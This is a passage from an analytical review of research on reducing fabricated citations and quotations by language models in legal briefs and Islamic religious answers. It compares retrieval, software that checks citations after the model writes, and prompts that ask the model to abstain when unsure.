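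It is also unclear whether retrieval reduced the number of wrong answers, because the paper separates wrong answers from abstentions only for the closed-book models. Before any extra training, Qwen3 4B was wrong on 45% of questions and gave no answer to 33%. With the tools, it still failed to answer 51% correctly. If it never abstained, its share of wrong answers rose from 45% to 51%, despite the much better score. The share was probably lower than 51%, but the missing breakdown matters because a believer asking about a religious duty may well prefer no answer to a wrong one.

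Retrieval is also limited by its collection, the Qur'an. Only 9.4% of the questions are on Qur'anic studies, while inheritance law and jurisprudence together make up 44%. The Qur'an states the main inheritance shares, but many rulings rest on hadith. One example in the researchers' instructions for writing questions asks whether a person must wash again before prayer after eating camel meat. The answer comes from a hadith, so searching the Qur'an won't find it. The benchmark also leaves out questions that schools of Islamic law answer differently, so the results provide little evidence about how retrieval handles disagreement.

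*Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a public Islamic assistant with a similar design, which people have accessed more than 1.9 million times. It looks up the exact text of verses and checks quotations as well as generating answers.

### Quotations that are authentic by construction

If software takes both the words of a quotation and the name of its author from one database record, the model cannot invent either. *QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar system on famous quotations. The task was to fill a gap in a passage with a suitable quotation. When GPT-4o worked from memory, 79% of its quotations were real, but only 23% matched the author or source that the passage called for. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the second measure, with 39%, though these models are now old.

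QUILL searched a database of 32,022 quotations in English and Chinese, ranked the results by how well they fitted the passage and how fresh they were, and gave the model the top quotation with its author or source. It scored 100% on both measures.

A perfect score was close to inevitable, because the researchers checked whether a quotation was real by first looking it up in their own database, where QUILL had found it. The result shows that QUILL uses its database, so its quotations are only as reliable as its records. Much of the English material came from websites such as BrainyQuote and Goodreads. When annotators checked 100 entries from each of the three parts of the collection, they confirmed 99 in English, 97 in modern Chinese and 98 in classical Chinese. About 2% were therefore faulty, and QUILL would present them as genuine. This should be a smaller problem for the Qur'an or an official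 series of law reports, because an institution maintains the text.

The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of quotation either. The best ranking method put the expected quotation first in 49% of tests and among the top three in 67%. When it put a different quotation first, that quotation may or may not have been usable. In a legal brief, a poor choice could produce a misgrounded claim.

QUILL also leaves the last step to the model, which "inserts and rewrites" the quotation as it produces the finished text and could misquote it. In a stricter design, the model would write only a placeholder for the quotation, such as a verse number, and software would paste in the stored words. The quotation would then always match the database, though the model would still explain what it means.

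### A randomised trial with law students

The experiments so far scored what a system produced on its own. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of people using such a tool for legal work. The 2025 working paper reports 127 upper-level students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version.

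The students did six tasks of the kind junior lawyers do, including analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned them to use Vincent AI, a legal research tool with retrieval; OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering; or no AI.

The researchers found 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, 4 in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview, according to a passage of the working paper quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). vLex, which made Vincent AI at the time, announced that its tool hallucinated "even less" than the students, a claim based on a difference of one hallucination. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude more cautiously in the published abstract that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

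If all 127 students completed all six tasks and the three conditions were equally common, each condition covered about 254 pieces of work. That would mean 1.2 hallucinations per 100 pieces with Vincent AI, 1.6 with no AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. The difference between the two tools is more persuasive than the difference between Vincent AI and no AI, but it isn't conclusive. If the tools were equally prone to hallucinate and the hallucinations were independent, a split between them at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

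The trial also can't show that retrieval caused the difference. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts suited to the task and the user's uploaded documents. Students with Vincent AI therefore had help with both retrieval and prompting, while students with o1-preview had neither. A trial that isolated retrieval would give both groups the same model and prompts, and turn on retrieval for only one group. The counts also come from finished work, after students had the chance to remove mistakes, so they reveal little about how often either tool hallucinated.

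The other results complicate the case for retrieval. LawNext reports that both tools improved overall quality on four of the six tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and by 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. o1-preview, which worked without retrieval, also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. In this trial, therefore, Vincent AI was associated with fewer hallucinations and o1-preview with better legal reasoning. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and LawNext noted in 2025 that legal products were already doing so.

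Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but no money, so the funding gives no particular reason for suspicion.

### What supporters concede

The companies selling these tools accept that retrieval does not remove every error. Wellen, a vice president at LexisNexis, wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool is fully accurate. LexisNexis guarantees only the linked citations. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that most of the attorneys it consulted thought the benefits of its research tool outweighed an occasional error, because they would find the error when they read the primary law. That is a reasonable argument for a careful lawyer with access to Westlaw, but it depends on the lawyer reading the cases, and in *Mata* nobody looked them up before filing.

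Clio, which now owns Vincent, says that retrieval "doesn't eliminate hallucinations". According to Clio, fabricated authorities become less of a concern with retrieval, but there is more concern that the tool will mischaracterise or misapply real ones. Magesh and colleagues met an error of that kind when they asked Lexis+ AI about the fictional Judge Wilgarten and it offered a real opinion by a different judge. LexisNexis's promise doesn't cover these errors, because the linked case is real.

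Even this limited guarantee holds only if the model uses what the search found. A model can instead answer from memory, and may be more likely to when the collection has nothing on the point. Lexis+ AI sometimes gives a citation without a link, and Wellen advises users to check each of these for accuracy.

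## The case for checking citations outside the model

Wellen's advice to check unlinked citations relies on the user, and the users in *Mata* did not check. Supporters of outside checking want software to do it every time. After the model finishes writing, a program compares each citation or quotation with an authoritative record and shows the reader only those that pass. Supporters argue that prompting and retrieval only make errors rarer, because the model still chooses the words.

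In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) had six models answer 251 questions in Arabic with evidence from the Qur'an and hadith, and specialists marked every quotation right or wrong. One model, a version of Google's small Gemma 2 with extra training, quoted 65% of verses and 38% of hadiths correctly from memory. With retrieval, those figures rose to 82% and 63%, which still left nearly one verse in five wrong. The marking was strict enough to count a truncated verse as an error. Instructions don't eliminate errors either, since the models in Naser's audit invented some papers despite being told to cite only those they were confident existed.

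Another advantage of a lookup is that its result doesn't depend on how much probability the model assigned to the citation. ChatGPT responded that *Varghese* was a real case, but looking up the citation it gave would have led to a different case.

### Matching an altered verse

A checker has to find each quotation or citation in the answer, look it up, compare it with the record, and then correct, remove or flag whatever doesn't match. Suppose a chatbot quotes the opening of Qur'an 2:183 as "O you who believe, fasting has been made obligatory for you." The verse says "prescribed". In Arabic, the model has written *furiḍa* instead of *kutiba*, and the other six words of the clause are right. Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues (2025), in *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1*, describe a system that would handle this roughly as follows:

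1. Find the quotation. A language model copies out the answer and puts markers around anything presented as a verse or a hadith.
2. Normalise it. Software strips out punctuation and diacritics and gives variant forms of a letter a single spelling.
3. Try an exact match. These seven words don't occur in this order anywhere in the Qur'an, so the search fails.
4. Collect close candidates. An index brings up verses that share words with the quotation. Verse 2:183 shares six of the seven. Verse 2:178, which opens the same way but prescribes retribution for murder, shares five.
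5. Measure the similarity. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the seven words of the clause gives 6/7, or 0.86, for 2:183 and 5/7, or 0.71, for 2:178.
6. Decide. The cut-off for correcting a verse is 0.85, so the software replaces the quotation with the stored text of 2:183. If no verse had reached the cut-off, it would have marked the quotation as uncorrectable. (The real system also gives some weight to similarity of meaning.)

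Counting letters instead of words changes the result in this example. In modern spelling the clause has 30 letters, and the wrong word changes three of them, so the score is 27/30, or 0.90. That score is high enough to pass the cut-off Omayrah and colleagues used to judge whether a verse was authentic. A measure that works well for finding the intended verse can therefore be too loose for checking its wording.

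Requiring an exact match can also cause errors by rejecting genuine verses, because the reference text keeps the traditional Uthmani spelling of the Qur'an while models often use modern spelling. In a trial on practice data, 95% of the verses that passed an exact match were genuine, but only 85% of the genuine verses passed. With a cut-off of 0.90, both figures were 93%. With a loose cut-off of 0.65, 97% of genuine verses passed, but 14% of the verses that passed were wrong.

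ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025), in *TCE at IslamicEval 2025*, used loose matching only to fetch candidate verses, then had GPT-4o compare the quotation with each candidate word for word. This worked better than Omayrah's method, but GPT-4o still accepted too many near misses. On practice data, about 13% of the quotations it accepted were wrong. Removing the diacritics lowered its accuracy from 90% to 87%. *Visual Sanad* (2026) reports a similar bias in models that check Qur'anic citations in images. Strong models could do the task, but many open-weight ones tended to call citations valid. Software that standardises the spelling and then compares the text word by word does not have this bias.

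### Finding errors is easier than correcting them

IslamicEval 2025 was a public competition built on the six models' answers. Thirteen teams reached its final phase, but only five entered the part on detecting and correcting false quotations. The others worked on finding passages that answer a question. The detection part had three tasks, each with 104 test answers.

| Task | Best score | Score for a blanket answer |
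| --- | --- | --- |
| Find every quotation | 90.06 | 36.17, for marking nothing |
| Judge whether each one is right | 89.82% | 70.00%, for calling them all right |
| Correct the wrong ones | 68.18% | 67.52%, for calling them all uncorrectable |

The first score is an F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the quotations and marks little else. Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025, *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*) won the first task with OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code to count characters. ElKoumy's team won the second task, and Omayrah's team won the third.

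Correction was much the hardest task. The winning score was less than a point above what a team would have got by declaring every error beyond repair. The published percentages all fit a test set of 308 wrong quotations, 208 of which had no genuine original. If that was the test set, the winner got 210 right, two more than that baseline. So for almost every quotation the system restored, it also attached a real verse or hadith to an invented quotation that should have had none. Such a correction replaces an invented source with authentic scripture that may not support the sentence, and so could leave the reader with a misgrounded claim.

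More computing power didn't solve this. Al Adel and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full texts and a tool for searching them, and it scored 61.04%. Their own system, which uses less computing power and tries exact matches before progressively looser ones, scored 66.56%. Both scored lower than the blanket answer. Omayrah and colleagues attribute the difficulty to inventions that share a theme with a real verse but hardly any of its words, which makes it unclear whether the model was misquoting a real verse.

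*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) reports a smaller gap between the two abilities when checking whole answers. Ziani's system correctly classified 93.5% of answers as hallucinated or not, and picked the true answer from six options 89.5% of the time. These scores may overstate its accuracy, because the training data included 600 examples from the same benchmark. In one case, the system rejected the claim that Anas ibn Mālik was the last of the Prophet's companions to die, then chose Anas ibn Mālik as the right answer.

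Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent false quotations during generation, for instance through retrieval, instead of correcting them afterwards. Their results are a good argument against automatic correction but a much weaker one against checking, because software can remove or flag a false quotation without knowing what the model should have written. Many errors also remained in their own tests when the models used retrieval.

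The competition tested little besides the wording of quotations. It didn't check verse numbers, so a perfect quotation with a wrong citation would pass, and it didn't check whether a quotation was relevant to the question.

### Staying silent when models disagree

Every team in the competition had to give an answer for every quotation. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, added the option of abstaining. For each wrong quotation they collected seven proposed corrections, some from model outputs that others had published and some from their own runs with different families of models. If the seven largely agree, the system gives the majority answer. If they disagree too much, it says nothing. (Naser's audit used agreement in a similar way to separate real papers from invented ones.)

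The researchers set the threshold for "too much" with a calibration set, a group of examples whose right answers are already known, which they get by splitting the labelled examples 60/40. At each candidate threshold, they count how many quotations the system answers and how many of those answers are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they use a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the count. For example, if a system answers 100 quotations and gets 6 wrong, the observed rate is 6% but the 95% upper bound is about 11.5%. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so they raise the bound further to cover all of them.

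When the system declined to answer on 14% of quotations, it beat the reference score from the competition's leaderboard. When it declined on 44%, 94% of its answers were right. The statistical bound guarantees an error rate in this region, but that rate must be somewhat higher than the 6% observed. Out of 100 wrong quotations, the system would answer about 53 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and leave 44 unanswered. The competition's winner, which had to answer everything, got about 68 right and 32 wrong.

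That is a good trade-off for scripture, where a confident error does more harm than an omission. But the comparison is rough, because Rushdi and colleagues used the development set and the organisers have not released the test labels. The guarantee also holds only if future quotations resemble the calibration examples. If all seven models learned the same popular misquotation, they would agree on it.

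### Planted errors in legal briefs

Law has no single short text to search, so a legal checker has to find the right opinion before it can compare anything. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those passages. The other 300 were older models' summaries of court rulings. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 accurate.

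Five models could use tools for up to 30 steps per passage to look up citations in CourtListener (a free database of US court opinions), open an opinion, search within it or search the web. The test also included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The table shows the share of errors that three of the six checkers caught in 390 test passages.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
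| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent case | Invented a series of law reports and random numbers | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
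| Misrepresented ruling | Had a model alter the ruling, or used a false summary | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The nonexistent cases were easier to spot than most real fabrications, because the series of law reports was fictitious too. The mismatched cases are closer to *Varghese*, whose citation belonged to a different case. GPT-5 and Gemini also caught all of those. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all errors with tools and 58.2% without them.

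Wrong page numbers were hard to check, mainly because the information was missing. Many page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models opened had no page numbers or no usable text. A subscription to those services might fix this, but a better model would not.

The checkers also raised false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were planted errors or known mistakes. Judging by its scores, it caught about 265 of 314 errors and raised about 385 false alarms. Claude Code caught fewer errors, about 197, but raised only about 60 false alarms. A larger share of flags would probably be false in ordinary use, since most real briefs contain fewer errors than these passages did.

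Some false alarms came from treating "not in the database" as "not real". The test passages contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere first. In the original briefs, about one in ten distinct citations was missing from that lookup. A program that deleted every citation it couldn't find would therefore delete many genuine ones. It should have a third verdict, "could not check", and pass those citations to a person.

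Even so, the checkers were useful on real documents. GPT-5's flags led the researchers to more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made years earlier, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460". But thorough checking took many steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 per passage, although the median passage had only two citations, and it ran out of steps on 29.5% of passages. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

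### Real cases that don't support the claim

Finding the right opinion is only half of the job. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested the other half by giving each model the full opinion and asking whether it supported a one-line claim. They used 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The researchers had a language model write true notes in this style, then had it produce false ones of two kinds:

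- Refuted claims contradict the opinion. The model reversed the outcome, removed a condition from a rule, swapped one name for another, or credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge.
- Unsupported claims have no basis in the opinion. The model added a precedent that the court never mentioned, an argument that it never addressed, or a plausible detail such as the length of a sentence.

Of the 3,396 claims, half were refuted, a quarter were supported and a quarter were unsupported. Seven models classified them without further training. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 97%, and the other six ranged from 81% to 95%. However, the researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to collect their sample notes and apparently to write the claims, which may have given it an advantage.

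The models were much better at detecting contradictions than at detecting missing support. On average, they labeled 4.3% of refuted claims as supported, but 15.4% of unsupported ones. The rate for unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. This is a serious weakness because a model that fills a gap from memory tends to produce claims the source never addresses.

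The models were least accurate on false claims that added a precedent, classifying only 72% of them correctly on average. Yet these should be among the easiest to check with ordinary software. If a note says that the court distinguished a certain case, a text search can show whether the opinion names that case. Developers could run this search first and use a model only for the remaining claims.

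One unsupported claim described an appeal as "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", and at least six of the seven models accepted the claim. That section does cover leaving the scene of such an accident, so the models were probably using their own knowledge of the statute. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words aren't in the source. Many lawyers would side with the models, though, which suggests that some of the measured errors come from a very strict definition of support. (Whether a ruling really establishes the rule cited can be a harder question still.)

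Only eight claims fooled all seven models, so a panel of different models might catch most of the errors that a single model misses. But a panel would multiply the work of a check that already requires reading the whole opinion.

Religious texts raise the same difficulty. Ziani's system accepted an answer that quoted a prayer from Qur'an 7:89 but credited it to the prophet Hūd instead of Shuʿayb, who speaks it in the Qur'an. A word-for-word check would approve this quotation because every word is genuine.

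### Repairing links and references

Academic references are easier to check because publishers deposit official records of authors, titles and dates. Web links are easier still. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined links from ten systems that had web search or similar retrieval. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a separate test across 32 fields, theology had the highest share of links that didn't work, at 11.4%, compared with 5.4% in business.

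Their checker, urlhealth, is 83 lines of code. It requests the page and, if the server reports that the page doesn't exist, looks for a copy in the archive. An archived copy means the page has gone offline, while the lack of one suggests the model invented the address. The researchers let three models use this tool on 435 questions and replace bad links before finishing their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also says that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which doesn't fit the 0.6% figure, but either is a big improvement on 16.0%. Another 10% to 20% of links remained uncertain, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

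GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. This is a strong reason to put the final decision outside the model. A few more lines of code could have deleted the flagged links, whatever the model did next.

Rao and Callison-Burch reached a similar conclusion about full references. In their study, models wrote entries using web search, then revised them against official records fetched by clibib, a tool that doesn't use a language model. This raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revising in a separate stage made only 0.8% of fields worse, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single stage.

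These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used clibib to build much of their answer key, although they cross-checked the key against other databases. The remaining errors show the risk of letting a model make the last edit. Where an official record exists, software could print it directly.

Neither repair tool checks whether the paper or page supports the sentence that cites it. A program needs only one request to check that a link works, but checking support requires finding the right passage and understanding both the passage and the claim.

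### Is a partial check worth having?

Critics can fairly object that these tools are best at catching errors that a careful reader would catch anyway. A simple lookup lets through claims that their cited sources don't support, and it might even make those claims more dangerous if readers take a "verified" label to mean that someone has checked them. Deleting a false citation can also leave a false sentence in place with no source.

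Supporters reply that a partial check still removes the most damaging errors, and *Mata* supports this. A lookup would have exposed the invented decisions, and a text search would have caught the false quotation from *Tseng*. Neither would have caught the misuse of *Begier* or the mistaken account of the Montreal Convention, but those are ordinary weaknesses in a brief, which the other side can answer. The invented cases, and the lawyers' refusal to admit to them, led to the sanctions. Similarly, for many religious believers, falsely attributing words to God or the Prophet is worse than offering a debatable interpretation of a real verse.

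This reply is convincing as long as the product accurately states what it has checked. Software can often reliably confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches, but a person usually still has to read the case to judge whether it supports the argument.

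## Do instructions make answers more accurate or only make refusals more common?

An instruction is meant to stop the model from writing a false citation, while outside checks catch it afterward. A warning such as "If you are not sure, say so" can reduce wrong answers in two ways. The model may use what it has learned more carefully and answer correctly, or it may decline to answer more often, which usually removes some right answers too.

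An instruction can lower the error rate by making answers more accurate or by making the model refuse more often. To tell the two apart, a study has to report how many questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined. Chao's scores for religious guidance combine too many qualities to separate these effects, and Naser never ran the audit's prompt without its warning, so the audit can't show what the warning changed.

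### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a student who doesn't know the answer should still guess. Similarly, a model with a 5% chance of naming the right case earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". The researchers looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers select and adjust models partly by these scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

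*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which gave no answer to most of the questions. A lawyer who has to sign a court brief would prefer GPT-5-mini because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

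The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let *t* be the confidence that a reader requires, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns 1 and a refusal 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) leaves *p* − *t*, so answering beats declining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

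Take *t* = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average and should answer. With a 70% chance it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues also explain why no instruction can correct some errors. They show that after initial training, a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The page number of an obscure court decision is a similar kind of fact, so an instruction can often do no more than make the model refuse to answer.

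### A threshold only helps a model that can judge its own chances

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in benchmark prompts, but an operator could put the same scoring rule in a system prompt. That rule is a more exact version of "cite only what you are sure of".

The formula assumes that the model has a decent estimate of *p*. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right moment but doesn't ensure that it knows its real chance of success. Suppose a model treats certain citations as 80% likely to be right when only half of them are. If *t* is 0.75, a model following the rule will answer every time and average 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point per question, which is worse than if it had declined them all.

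Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The 2026 study stated thresholds to four models that were then near the frontier: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally declined more questions as the threshold rose. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer loses one point, so the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Stating the rule raised that score from 43 to 46 for Gemini, from 7 to 14 for Claude, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok. This one added instruction therefore helped all four models, reducing wrong answers by 3 to 20 percentage points more than it reduced right answers.

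At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Those are the thresholds that matter for scripture and court filings, where few readers would accept an answer with only a 50% chance of being right.

A consistency check did about as well as stating the scoring rule in the prompt, or better. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and any disagreement counted as a refusal. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%.

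In another test, models barely responded to stated penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still almost never abstained, and their share of wrong answers stayed flat.

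### The wording matters more than the number

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) partly explains such mixed results. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on general knowledge questions. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", refusals rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased refusals, but they fell by less than one percentage point.

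So giving these models the option to refuse strongly affected their responses, but the level of confidence the prompt required hardly mattered. Even when Moon supplied the probability that a given answer was right, the models barely took the threshold into account. Larger models may do better, as the 2026 results from Kalai and colleagues suggest, but a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a model is considering how likely its answer is to be right.

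Small changes in wording can also determine whether an instruction works. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt used to set GPT-4o's confidence threshold had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases the researchers generated, 13 produced refusal rates above 80% at the highest threshold. Moon also trained a model to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered about 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. An operator who adds an instruction about style could therefore make a model less cautious without noticing.

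### What a refusal costs

Kalai and colleagues asked the two small OpenAI models the same questions again and told them to guess, which is the clearest way to see how many correct answers are lost when a model refuses.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
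| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5-mini avoided about 56 wrong answers and lost about 6 right ones by declining to answer, so declining did far more good than harm. This tendency came from training, since the model declined most questions without being told to. When instructed to guess, it almost always answered. o4-mini rarely declined even without that instruction.

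The trade-off was much worse for Moon's small models. When told never to abstain, they got about 47% of questions right. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, they got about 6% right and 1% wrong, and declined the rest. They lost roughly 41 right answers per 100 questions to avoid at most 52 wrong ones, a loss that counting only wrong answers would hide. A model that declined the same number of questions at random would have done only slightly worse.

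Moon got much better results from the same models by deciding outside the model which answers to withhold. The model answered every question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether its own answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgments into probabilities, and withheld any answer whose probability fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the system answered about 32% of all questions correctly and 14% incorrectly. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the known answers came from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated the system on one set and tested it on another, it sometimes did worse than if it had declined every question.

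### "I don't know" in four schools of Islamic law

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents FiqhQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can give a ruling according to a particular school of Sunni law and whether they decline to answer when they should. The paper quotes a proverb among Muslim jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. The benchmark has 960 question-and-answer pairs, made from 120 questions in two languages, with a separate answer for each of the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools. The rulings come from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia and mostly concern worship, along with marriage and divorce.

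One question is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is not present. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that the law does not prescribe this prayer, and they treat the Prophet's prayer for Najashi as a privilege unique to him. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that the law does prescribe it. A model that gives a Hanafi the Shafi'i answer distorts doctrine, even though that answer would be right for a Shafi'i.

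Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-4o did best in English. A grader rated 46% of its answers fully right, 38% partly right and 17% wrong. In Arabic, only 28% were fully right. The researchers then tested two warnings on a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language. The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest suspicion that it didn't know the answer, "or you will go to jail". The strict prompt added that the user would go to prison too, and that the model should answer only if it was "super confident".

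The table gives the clearest results. Fanar's share of right answers under the basic prompt is 100% minus the other two figures.

| Model, language and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic, basic | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, English, basic | 56% | 45% | 0% |
| Fanar, English, basic | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| Fanar, English, strict | 42% | 54% | 4% |

Whether Gemini's 1% error rate is a success for the warning depends on what the refusals replaced. On the full set of Arabic questions without a warning, 26% of Gemini's answers were fully right, 51% partly right and 23% wrong. With the warning, the grader marked answers only as right or wrong. If the partly right answers count as wrong, the warning removed about 73 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions. If they count as right, it removed about 22 wrong answers and 68 right ones. In the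 first case the warning would be a clear improvement for a religious chatbot, but in the second it would make the chatbot nearly useless. Atif and colleagues note that an answer could be rated partly right just for adding relevant information, so the real effect probably lies between the two.

Gemini's refusals also don't track its knowledge very well. Under the same basic prompt it declined 90% of questions in Arabic and only about 20% in English. It was weaker in Arabic, but not by nearly enough to justify that difference. (Its reported English figures add up to 105%, so at least one of them is off.)

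GPT-4o failed in the opposite way. When the prompt threatened it with jail, it answered every English question and got nearly half of them wrong. The strict prompt made it decline more often, but in Arabic it still declined only 38% of questions and got 30% wrong.

Fanar's English results are the strangest, because it declined fewer questions under the stricter prompt. With 48 questions, the percentages work out to 12 refusals under the basic prompt and 2 under the strict one. Right answers rose from 13 to 20 and wrong ones from 23 to 26. About seven of the ten extra answers were therefore right, which suggests that Fanar declined many questions under the basic prompt that it could have answered. The strict prompt also told the model to act as a specialist in the relevant school, and this may have outweighed the warnings.

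The samples are small, and GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own. Its agreement with human annotators was acceptable in English and barely acceptable in Arabic. The study can't show whether a warning prevents false citations, since both prompts told the models to leave out proofs from the Qur'an and the Sunna, the Prophet's example. It does show that the same warning can lead one model to refuse almost every question and another to refuse none.

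### Obeying the date limit

An instruction can also fail while the model appears to follow it. GPT-4o's references, for example, were correctly dated but mostly untraceable. In that experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked four models 144 questions, each requesting evidence on a claim. There were 24 questions from each of six areas, including medicine and the humanities. They tried five prompts and collected 17,443 references. Software marked a reference as verified if it closely matched a record in a scholarly database, unresolved if the match was partial, and fabricated if nothing came close.

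Claude Sonnet did best of the four. These are its results under each prompt:

| Prompt | Verified | Fabricated | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five references | 38.1% | 15.7% | 46.2% |
| Five references within a range of years | 11.9% | 34.7% | 53.3% |
| Eight references for a survey of the field | 47.5% | 16.1% | 36.4% |
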